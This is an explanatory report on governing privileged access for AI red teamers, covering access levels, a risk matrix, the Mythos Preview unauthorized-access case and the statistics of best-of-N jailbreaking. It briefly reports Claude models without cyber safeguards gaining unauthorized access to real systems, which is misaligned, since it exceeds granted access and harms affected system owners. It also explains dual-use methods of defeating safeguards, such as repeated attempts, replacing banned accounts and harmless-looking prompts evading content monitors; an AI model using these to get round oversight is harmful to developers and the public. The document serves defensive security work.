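# Governing privileged red-team access to AI models

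## What red teamers are allowed to do, and why

Red teaming means trying, with authorisation, to make a system fail or misbehave so that its owner can find and fix its weaknesses. Companies that build large AI models red-team them before release and often afterwards. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) may be an employee, an outside firm, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or another AI model that generates attacks automatically. Many evaluators have privileged access, meaning permissions that ordinary users of the released product lack.

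The permissions red teamers need depend on what they want to find out. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list four kinds of assessment in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Capability assessments measure what harm a model could enable without safeguards. Propensity assessments test for deception, sabotage and other behaviour the developer did not intend. Safeguard tests check whether someone can get round the model's protections, and uplift studies measure how much a model helps a malicious person carry out a harmful task. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term "red teaming" only for stress-testing safeguards. In practice the same outside teams often measure capability too, so they need access to the model both with and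 without its safeguards.

### The safeguards under test

A released model normally has three layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block prohibited inputs or outputs. The third layer is account enforcement, in which the developer warns, slows or bans accounts that break the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the layers fit together in one product. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower reasoning model works out where the answer falls in OpenAI's list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. An account that repeatedly triggers these checks may face manual review, a stricter configuration or a ban. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise combines classifiers with safety training,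 access controls and monitoring after the fact.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. It leaves the model unchanged, and its effect ends with the session. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without redesign. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that some probably exist for any model built by deep learning, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The result of a safeguard test is therefore closer to an estimate of the hours or attempts a jailbreak takes than to a pass or a fail. Privileges that speed up the tester lower that estimate,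 so readers of the results need to know which ones the tester had.

### The privileges and their purposes

The most consequential privilege is access to a reduced-safeguard configuration, a version of the model with refusals or classifiers weakened or switched off. The most extreme version is a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, harmful or not. Capability tests need such versions because evaluators can't always tell a refusal from an inability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released product's guardrails can hide the full extent of what a model can do. OpenAI reports that, under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw. Under the looser settings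 that OpenAI grants to vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers also received models for safeguard tests, ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also helped them score how harmful an answer was.

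Evaluators also need many attempts, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures and calling the model safe. Evaluators therefore ask for high or unlimited usage limits. They also ask for resets, which return the model, conversation or test environment to its starting state so that each attempt begins under the same conditions. Charnock and colleagues note that ordinary rate limits can keep a test from reaching statistical significance. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra, the model succeeds against an attacker with *n* attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. Cybersecurity evaluations run many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

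Anyone who sends thousands of prohibited requests looks like an attacker, and an ordinary account would be banned for it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) discloses that the company switched off its banning system for its work with AISI on biological safeguards. Such an exemption lets testing continue without interruption and helps keep the model's behavior consistent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, so a tester without an exemption could end up measuring a more cautious model partway through her work.

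The exemption also prevents the exercise from fully testing the third layer. Towards the end of the 2025 collaboration, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have flagged a real attacker doing the same, and that the account would eventually have been banned. The flags make this a reasonable inference, but the exercise could not test it directly because bans were switched off.

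Some evaluators have a logging exemption, under which the developer does not record, or does not keep, some or all of their activity. One form is zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it as keeping neither prompts nor responses once the system has processed a request, and OpenAI has given it to outside assessors "where needed". The usual reason for an exemption is to keep test questions secret, because a model that has seen them in advance gets an inflated score. Google DeepMind (2026) says that zero-logging protocols, together with contracts, have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. The other reason is to protect state secrets. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and a prompt based on classified knowledge of weapons would reveal that knowledge to anyone who could read the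 log. The drawback is that the developer can see less of what happens. Some serious risks may only become visible across several interactions, as OpenAI acknowledges, and those interactions are harder to connect when nobody keeps the content.

Red teamers testing agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools, need to run code and sometimes use a network, because real attackers can do both. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an outsider remote control of the systems the agent could reach in that session. The team could not have demonstrated it through questions and answers alone. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Evaluators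 normally run such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a test from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic now asks outside cyber testers to block internet access unless an evaluation requires it.

The remaining privilege is knowledge of the defences. Anthropic gave government red teamers its safeguard architecture, its documented vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and direct access to classifier scores. OpenAI gave AISI internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. Classifier scores help testers because they show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which a refusal alone does not. Evaluators call a test black-box when testers see only the model's outputs, grey-box when they see some of the internals, and white-box when they have full access, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained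 model). Four private organisations tested Astra with grey-box access that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That result deserves more weight than the same result from black-box testers.

Many of these arrangements are voluntary, and a developer can narrow them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, so Anthropic could not use AISI's findings on the model to change the safeguards before launch.

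### One tester's day

Leila, an imaginary tester, works for an outside firm hired to evaluate an unreleased model. She signs in with her credential, an access token that opens a testing interface closed to the public. She first tests the model's capabilities by giving a helpful-only version forty cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox, where it can write and run code and reach a small imitation of a company network. A script runs each task fifty times and wipes the sandbox after each run. The tasks are her firm's private property, so all 2,000 runs use a connection with zero data retention.

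After lunch she switches to the version with safeguards on and starts looking for a universal jailbreak. She can see the developer's content rules and a classifier score for each reply. By three o'clock she has set off several hundred flags, which would probably have lost a paying customer their account, but hers is exempt. At six she hands the search to an AI agent and goes home. Her token stays valid while the agent tries variations through the night.

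### Three ways it goes wrong

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into adversarial exploitation, unintentional compromise and model misbehaviour, and all three could arise during Leila's day.

Adversarial exploitation is the deliberate use of access to steal, manipulate or weaponise a model. Leila could do this herself, which would make it a case of insider risk. Insider risk covers anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, acts under coercion or makes a harmful mistake. Charnock and colleagues give the clearest malicious example, an evaluator who wants to mount a cyberattack and asks the helpful-only model for assistance. A thief who had tricked Leila out of her token could also exploit the model. The thief would have a model that does not refuse and an account that nobody will ban, and the morning's connection would leave no record of what was asked. Similar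 thefts have happened with ordinary software. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen the tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and had used them to extract large volumes of data.

Unintentional compromise can happen when a careless tester saves a transcript containing a working jailbreak to a shared folder, or when the developer leaves the sandbox connected to the internet overnight. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent. They classify the case as accidental exposure. But somebody must have uploaded the files, so the leak involved both weak controls at Meta and a deliberate act by someone else, and one incident can easily belong to two categories.

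Model misbehaviour is when a model acts against its developer's intentions without any outsider causing it. In Leila's day, that could be the model under test in the morning or the agent doing the testing at night. The RUSI report largely sets this category aside and focuses on what people do. That limit matters more after the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment online. OpenAI now plans its cyber safeguards around both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

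Of the three categories, accidents and misbehaving models are better documented publicly than malicious insiders, though a malicious insider with a logging exemption would also be the hardest to detect. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical, that companies disclose few incidents, and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations. None of those examples shows an evaluator using test access to attack someone, and Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

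### Better tests, better prizes

Testers with weak access can miss a dangerous capability that the model has. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative, and it leaves the developer falsely reassured when deciding whether to release the model. Stronger access makes the results more accurate, but it also makes testers more attractive targets, because the access that helps them find weaknesses would help a thief exploit them. RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix grades this risk by type of access.

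A login that reaches a model with its safeguards off is also worth far more to a criminal than a red teamer's login was a few years ago, because models have become more capable. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack from them without guidance from the supervising experts. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the production protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

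Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical controls from other industries can probably contain the risks. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. The second point is weaker than the first. A company's willingness shows that it expects to benefit, but a hospital or bank that could be attacked with a stolen helpful-only model has no say in the decision. A stronger reason for deep access is that without it, testers may miss dangerous capabilities that are then released with the product.

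Good testing also doesn't require every privilege at once. Leila's capability test required reduced safeguards and confidentiality for her firm's tasks, but no view of the classifiers. Her jailbreak search required classifier scores and an exemption from bans, but the safeguards had to stay on, and it didn't need confidentiality because it used no private test questions. A single token granted all these privileges at all times only because someone had set it up that way.

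## Granting access and taking it back

An informal arrangement can easily produce a single token like Leila's, with every privilege switched on at all hours. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outside testers access to the most capable models, and call current access decisions ad hoc. A developer can do better with a fixed procedure that starts with the tester's request and ends when someone confirms that the access is gone.

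### From request to revocation

The tester begins by requesting access and stating the purpose of the test narrowly enough to show which privileges it requires. "Evaluate the model's cyber capabilities" is too broad because it would justify almost any privilege, while "Count how many of these forty tasks the model completes when it doesn't refuse" justifies only a few. The tester also names the people who will do the work and gives the dates.

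The two sides then choose the least access that serves the purpose, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only what their test requires, and developers to build test environments that make it technically difficult to extract more. A developer that prefers an easy test can abuse the rule by citing it to refuse access that the tester needs. The record should therefore include any refusal and what the test can no longer establish as a result.

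Someone outside the testing team approves the request. Testers usually want more access, and a tester facing a deadline is badly placed to refuse their own request. Charnock and colleagues list separation of duties among the controls that AI companies could borrow from audits in other industries. Here it means that whoever requests a permission cannot also grant it. The approver might be a security manager at the developer with no stake in the result or the release date. For an outside test, a manager at the tester's firm should also confirm that the named person still works there and needs the access. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be short of staff who know how to run such controls, and they suggest a dedicated liaison to coordinate each evaluation. The liaison can collect requests but shouldn't approve them if they are responsible for finishing the evaluation on time.

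The developer then issues a separate credential to each person and each automated agent. If five people share a login, nobody can tell which of them did what, and cutting off one means cutting off all five. Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and hardware security keys, small devices that the user must have in hand.

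Every credential needs an expiry date from the start, and software should enforce it. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries, where companies give auditors temporary accounts that disable themselves. If the date appears only in a contract, access continues until somebody remembers to end it, and nobody complains in the meantime. With automatic expiry, access ends even if everyone forgets about it, and a tester who still needs it will soon ask for more time. That request should go back to the approver.

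While the test runs, someone should regularly compare the lists of existing accounts, accounts in use and approved accounts. The comparison reveals dormant accounts, which still work although their owners have stopped using them. These are useful to attackers because the owner is unlikely to notice someone else signing in. Accounts should also be reviewed whenever a tester changes jobs or the test changes scope.

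To revoke access, the developer must close the account, stop any jobs still running and cancel every token the account has produced. The attackers who robbed Drift also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access without signing in again. These tokens may keep working after the owner changes the password. The simplest check is to try the old credential and confirm that the system refuses it. A tester who has downloaded transcripts or internal documents will still have them after access is revoked, so the contract should require the firm to destroy them.

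### Three levels of access

Choosing the least access is easier when the company and the testers describe access in the same terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how much of the model testers can access, how much the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Before release, testers can query the model, versions saved during training and helpful-only variants. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and switch the input and output classifiers on or off. The company tells them which dual-use topics the training data covered, what instructions the deployed model runs under and what safeguards protect it. It also tells them whether its own evaluations produced conflicting results. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for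 a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

AL2 adds grey-box access and suits a model with a significant jump in capability. Testers can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. They can change how it picks each word and see the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced, which allows more precise estimates from fewer runs. They also see how the classifiers respond. The company explains its evaluation methods in detail and shares non-public settings for the tools and data the model can reach.

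AL3 adds white-box access for cases where a release decision depends on the evaluation. Testers can view and change the model's activations (the internal signals it produces while processing a prompt) and examine its gradients, which show how small changes to its weights would affect the output. They can define the reward used in further training and inspect the classifiers separately from the model. The company gives them full internal reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and its rules for employees' access. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

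The levels follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers should provide "appropriate" access, a term the code doesn't define. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice in the code, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, and they accept that others may read the code differently. Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. In practice, outside evaluators have had much less time, such as about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

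A higher access level gives a deeper view of the model but does not always carry more risk. AL1 already includes the helpful-only model and the ability to turn off the classifiers, which is all a criminal would need to get help with a cyberattack. AL3's gradients would add little for him, but a competitor trying to copy the model would value them more than the missing safeguards. The labels are also used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt them but describe AL1 as querying the model and reading its outputs, without mentioning helpful-only variants, and they move the raw chain of thought up to AL2. A contract should therefore list each privilege, because "AL1 access" alone does not specify whether the safeguards are on.

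### The Access–Risk Matrix

RUSI's matrix sets types of access against the ways in which each could go wrong. Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven types:

- querying the model
- reading its internals
- writing to its internals, which includes fine-tuning and changing safety controls
- its configuration
- training and evaluation data
- the tools and connections around the model
- the computers it runs on

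They name seven categories of risk and add weaponisation as a possible outcome. A high rating means the type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps but is not the main mechanism, and low means it contributes indirectly or to a limited degree. Their ratings for query access and write access follow.

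| Risk | Meaning | Query access | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | High |
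| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains a tester's credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts its authorised period and someone exploits it | Medium | High |

Write access ranks as the most dangerous type overall because its holder can tamper with the model directly, which changes how it behaves for everyone who uses it afterwards. Query access and evaluation results rank lowest, but query access still carries a medium risk of theft because someone who sends enough queries can train an imitation on the answers.

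These ratings describe how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The matrix also has no row for a model with its safeguards already off. A helpful-only model has nothing to jailbreak, so the high rating for jailbreaking does not apply to it. The medium rating for weaponisation looks too low for such a model if it is capable enough, because under RUSI's definition, access that an attacker would struggle without should be rated high.

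The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues developed in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The project drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, as well as published research and reported incidents. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google, one of the developers concerned, supported the project, though the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent Google's views. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them as real evaluations produce data.

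Hurel and colleagues also limit their scope to closed models, and to access by outside evaluation companies and independent researchers. The matrix leaves out a developer's own red teamers, who may have deeper access than any outsider. It also marks credential compromise as not applicable to tools and connections, although that category includes authentication tokens and an earlier table in the same report links it to credential compromise. A developer should check whether the risks in cells marked this way apply to its own systems.

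### RUSI's table of controls

Hurel and colleagues pair the risks with controls and divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures. The main ones appear below, shortened.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Protected hardware for weights; environments that block export | Access limited to the evaluation; session logging and review | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
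| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments; interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting outputs to train a copy |
| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning only in a sandbox | Time-limited testing; coordinated disclosure | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Tiers of access by clearance or scope | Vetting of third parties | Deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities; protection for good-faith research |
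| Accidental exposure | Secure environments; tools that detect data leaks | Training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; least privilege | Training; monitoring for unusual use | Duty to report breaches; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular checks; termination checklists | End dates; identification of dormant accounts |

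The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares nearly all the others with the evaluator. Hurel and colleagues assign no control to the evaluator alone, but when Leila resigns, only her firm can know that day that her account should be closed. A contract can address this by requiring the firm to report departures within, for example, one working day.

The table has no row for model manipulation, even though write access is a major source of that risk. The nearest measure is the sandbox for fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks. The report also gives little evidence for the risk of access persistence. Its example is a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models that a contractor had left open to the public. The report acknowledges that this was a misconfiguration, and it cites no case of a tester's access being exploited after its end date. Automatic expiry is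 still worth having, because it takes little effort and also limits how long a stolen credential works.

### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 40 companies had access, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

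Anthropic confirmed very little of this. A spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through an outside vendor's environment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company also said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. Neither statement confirms who got in or how.

Bloomberg's fuller account comes from an unnamed person and is supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces the detailed passages. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work testing those models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models' online locations, and the group used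 it to guess Mythos Preview's location. The members reportedly wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. They avoided cybersecurity prompts and asked for things like simple websites, hoping that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The same person said they could also access several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days after the first report that the group still had access. How the investigation ended is unclear. Jungco described it as ongoing in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not mention the incident in its detailed 31 August post about security work that began the same April.

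If Bloomberg's source is right, the most important missing control was a check on whether each account was allowed to use each model. The contractor's permission to test some Anthropic models apparently gave access to others as well. A less predictable address would only have been harder to guess. If the server had checked the account against a list of people approved for Mythos Preview, it would have refused access even after a correct guess. The same check would have protected the other unreleased models. RUSI's table covers this check with access limited to the evaluation and interfaces limited to the task.

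An automatic end date might have stopped the group even earlier by closing the account before the model appeared, but only if the person's job had already ended. The reports don't make clear whether it had. According to the passages on Slashdot, the person had "performed contract work", which could describe a finished job or a current one.

Other people then used one contractor's access. A hardware key would have made it harder to share the login on the forum, but the contractor could still have entered requests for friends. Vetting individuals and holding them to a contract can discourage this but cannot technically prevent it.

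The group chose harmless prompts, such as a request for a simple website, which a monitor that only looks for dangerous content could miss. Comparing the accounts using Mythos Preview with the accounts approved for it could have exposed the group at its first request, whatever the prompt was. Once Anthropic knew, it needed a quick way to cut off the vendor's entire environment, even if that interrupted legitimate tests.

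The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* concludes that developers should not rely on vendor environments in place of technical controls. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, instead blamed the number of people with access. He thought it was probably in the thousands across the selected companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Wider access does add risk, but a shorter customer list would not by itself have closed the reported route, which ran through a contractor's testing permissions.

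### Standing access and access per task

The contractor's permission, as reported, resembles standing access, which stays valid even when its holder has no task to do. Per-task access covers one approved task and ends when that task is finished.

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. The effort reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the reduction was. Starting with standing access is sensible because revoking access cannot undo the theft of weights. But the reduction would not have stopped the use of Mythos Preview that Bloomberg described, which required only permission to send queries. Anthropic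 concedes that its work on containment and monitoring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Granting access per task shortens the time in which a thief could use a tester's account. Leila, for example, needs access for eight hours a day for ten days. A standing account that lasts a year is open to a thief for 8,760 hours, while a credential limited to her two-week test is open for 336. If she has to request a new credential each morning, and it lapses after eight hours, the total is 80 hours, less than 1% of the year. Risk falls by less than the hours do, because a thief who has taken over her computer can wait for her to sign in, and a dishonest tester can request access like anyone else.

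Approving access for each task also takes up people's time. An approver has to be available, even in the evening if a test breaks, and someone who approves thirty requests a day may stop reading them. The system that issues the permissions becomes a target for attackers. Automated accounts that run overnight jobs cannot wait for a person to approve each task. A reasonable compromise is to require approval per task for weights, write access and helpful-only models, where one misuse could do serious harm, and to allow credentials that last for the whole test when the safeguards are on.

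Employees need similar limits. Anthropic is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than those it set after the July incidents. An employee who starts such an agent by mistake already has valid access, so the system has to block the configuration, and an expiry date would not help.

### Vetted-access schemes

Some people need a less restricted model for their ordinary work. For example, security staff who look for flaws in their employer's software ask questions that a more restricted model refuses to answer. Developers have set up vetted-access schemes that check who applicants are and then relax the safeguards for them.

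OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system that lets cybersecurity researchers use more permissive versions of OpenAI's models for defensive work. They point out that it covers only cybersecurity, so an evaluator who tests a model's knowledge of biology or its tendency to deceive would need a separate arrangement.

For its restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected organisations rather than individuals. That is quicker when a developer wants to protect widely used software before a wider launch, but each organisation then decides which employees get access. Checking individuals gives the developer a clearer list of users, but keeping it current takes more work. The two approaches combine well. The developer approves the organisation, the organisation names its users, and the server admits only those users.

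Vetted access is harder to take back than access for a test, because a test ends on a known date and a security team may need a permissive model for years. The developer therefore has to set an end date by asking every member to reapply at intervals, and by removing those who have changed jobs or stopped using the model. Vetting also shows only that an applicant looked trustworthy on the day of the check. Six months later, someone else may be using the account, or the applicant's agents may stray from their task. Anthropic is writing practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, a later model that runs without cyber safeguards, to add to those it already asks evaluators to follow.

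### A register for one two-week test

A register shows the whole procedure on one page. Suppose Leila's firm has two weeks to test an unreleased model, measuring capabilities in the first week and searching for jailbreaks in the second. The developer replaces her single token with the following entries. All the approvers work for the developer, and none is on the team running the test.

| Privilege | Reason | Approver | Expiry | Revocation check |
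|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, queries only | Refusals would hide what the model can do on the forty tasks | Head of security | Friday, week 1, 16:00 | Request the model with the old credential and confirm that the system refuses |
| Sandbox with code tools and an imitation company network, no internet | The tasks require the model to run code | Infrastructure manager | Friday, week 1, 16:00 | Confirm deletion of the machines and any keys stored on them |
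| Zero data retention | The tasks are the firm's private property | Privacy manager | Friday, week 1, 16:00 | Send a harmless marked prompt in week 2 and find it in the log |
| Model with safeguards on, unlimited attempts | A jailbreak search needs many tries | Head of security | Friday, week 2, 16:00 | Request the model with the old credential and confirm that the system refuses |
| Classifier scores and content rules | Scores show how close a failed attempt came | Manager of the classifier service | Friday, week 2, 16:00 | Request a score and confirm refusal; obtain written confirmation that the firm has deleted the rules |
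| Exemption from bans | Several hundred flags would close the account | Head of account enforcement | Friday, week 2, 16:00 | Confirm that the enforcement system no longer lists the account as exempt |
| Agent's key for overnight runs in week 2, safeguards on | The search continues while Leila is away | Head of security | 08:00 each morning | Confirm that no jobs are running and that the old key fails |

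The expiry times fall on Friday afternoon so that someone can check the revocations before the weekend. Leila has separate credentials for the two weeks, and the agent never receives the one for the helpful-only model. Someone who stole her credential in the second week could try to jailbreak the model as often as they liked without being banned, and could see the classifier scores. That would still be serious, but the thief would have to break the safeguards before the model would help with an attack.

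The sandbox fails in the first week, and six of the forty tasks need repeating. The liaison adds new entries for the helpful-only model, the sandbox and zero data retention, limited to those six tasks and to Monday and Tuesday of the second week. The approvers sign the new entries, and the original ones still lapse on Friday. Leila runs the repeats with a new credential that can't access the classifier scores. The jailbreak search keeps its ordinary logging throughout.

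The Friday review also finds an unused account. The firm had requested it for a colleague who then went on holiday, so the developer closes it. If he joins the test later, the firm can request a new one.

Ten working days is half of what is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code, and the firm may well ask for more. The register makes that request easier to judge because it shows which privileges the extra time requires. A longer jailbreak search needs the classifier scores and the exemption from bans for another two weeks, but it doesn't need renewed access to the helpful-only model. The liaison marks an entry as closed only after the revocation check has succeeded, even if the entry's expiry date has passed.

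## Repeated attempts, resets and automated jailbreak search

The register for Leila's test allows unlimited attempts against the model with its safeguards on, whereas bans limit how often ordinary users can try. Because a model's answers vary, someone with enough tries can succeed with an attack that almost always fails.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that an attack works with probability *p* each time, and that no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case at least one succeeds, and the chance of that is

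1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this formula for jailbreaks and mathematical problems alike. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies it to models that solve ordinary problems by trying repeatedly. The results for three values of *p* are:

| Chance per attempt | 50 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
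|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1% | 9.5% |

Take an attack that works once in 10,000 tries. If the developer bans the account after 50 attempts, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of a success. A tester with 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance, and one with 100,000 is almost certain to succeed. The model and the attack are the same in all three cases. (Ten thousand attempts give one success on average, but some runs contain several successes and others none, which is why the chance is 63% and not 100%.)

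A ban limits the attempts per account, so an attacker can open more accounts. Two hundred accounts with 50 attempts each allow 10,000 attempts. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards. He says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that account bans are weak for now because banned accounts are cheap to replace through marketplaces that resell accounts. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would add a cost to each new account without requiring proof of identity. If the deposit were $20 and a ban forfeited it, losing 200 accounts to bans would cost $4,000.

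The same formula shows that a short test proves little. If 50 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, since at that rate 50 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty. Ruling out a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ *p* attempts, all of them failures, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

### When some requests are harder than others

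The average success rate across harmful requests rises more slowly with repeated attempts when some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success for half the requests in a test and a 1 in 100,000 chance for the other half. After 1,000 attempts at each request, nearly all the easy ones and about 1% of the hard ones have succeeded at least once, for an average of about 50%. If every request had the average chance of about 0.5% per attempt, the figure would be 99%.

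*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found a regular pattern in this slower growth. Across several models, and across attacks using text, images and audio, the average success rate fitted a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same number. If *b* were 0.5, for instance, a success rate of 37% after 100 attempts would rise to 73% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000. For a single request, a 37% chance of success within 100 attempts would rise to 99% within 1,000.

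Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference using the same data, which covered 159 harmful prompts. Each individual prompt followed the simple formula. The average followed a power law because the easy prompts succeeded early, leaving prompts with extremely low success rates. They proved that the power law appears only when the density of prompts with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the allowed attempts, so no hard prompts remained to slow the average.

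*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes how well the pattern holds, finding that attack success does not follow a clean power law. It also suggests that the speed-up in success other researchers had reported at very large numbers of attempts may only reflect the limited size of the datasets.

The dispute matters to anyone who wants to use a small test to predict the results of a much larger one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes making a modest number of attempts at each request, fitting a distribution to the success rates and extrapolating to a much larger number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a similar method needed far less sampling than fitting a curve to the averages, at least on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. Both methods depend on an assumption about the hardest requests. If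 a request fails 100 times out of 100, the tester can't tell whether its success rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and the success rate at larger numbers of attempts depends on those requests. An average across requests also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get an answer to one particular request.

### What a reset removes

The formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same conditions, and resets make that true. Without resets, a failed attempt can affect later ones. A refusal earlier in a conversation can make another refusal more likely, and a failed break-in during an agent test can crash a server or alert a defender.

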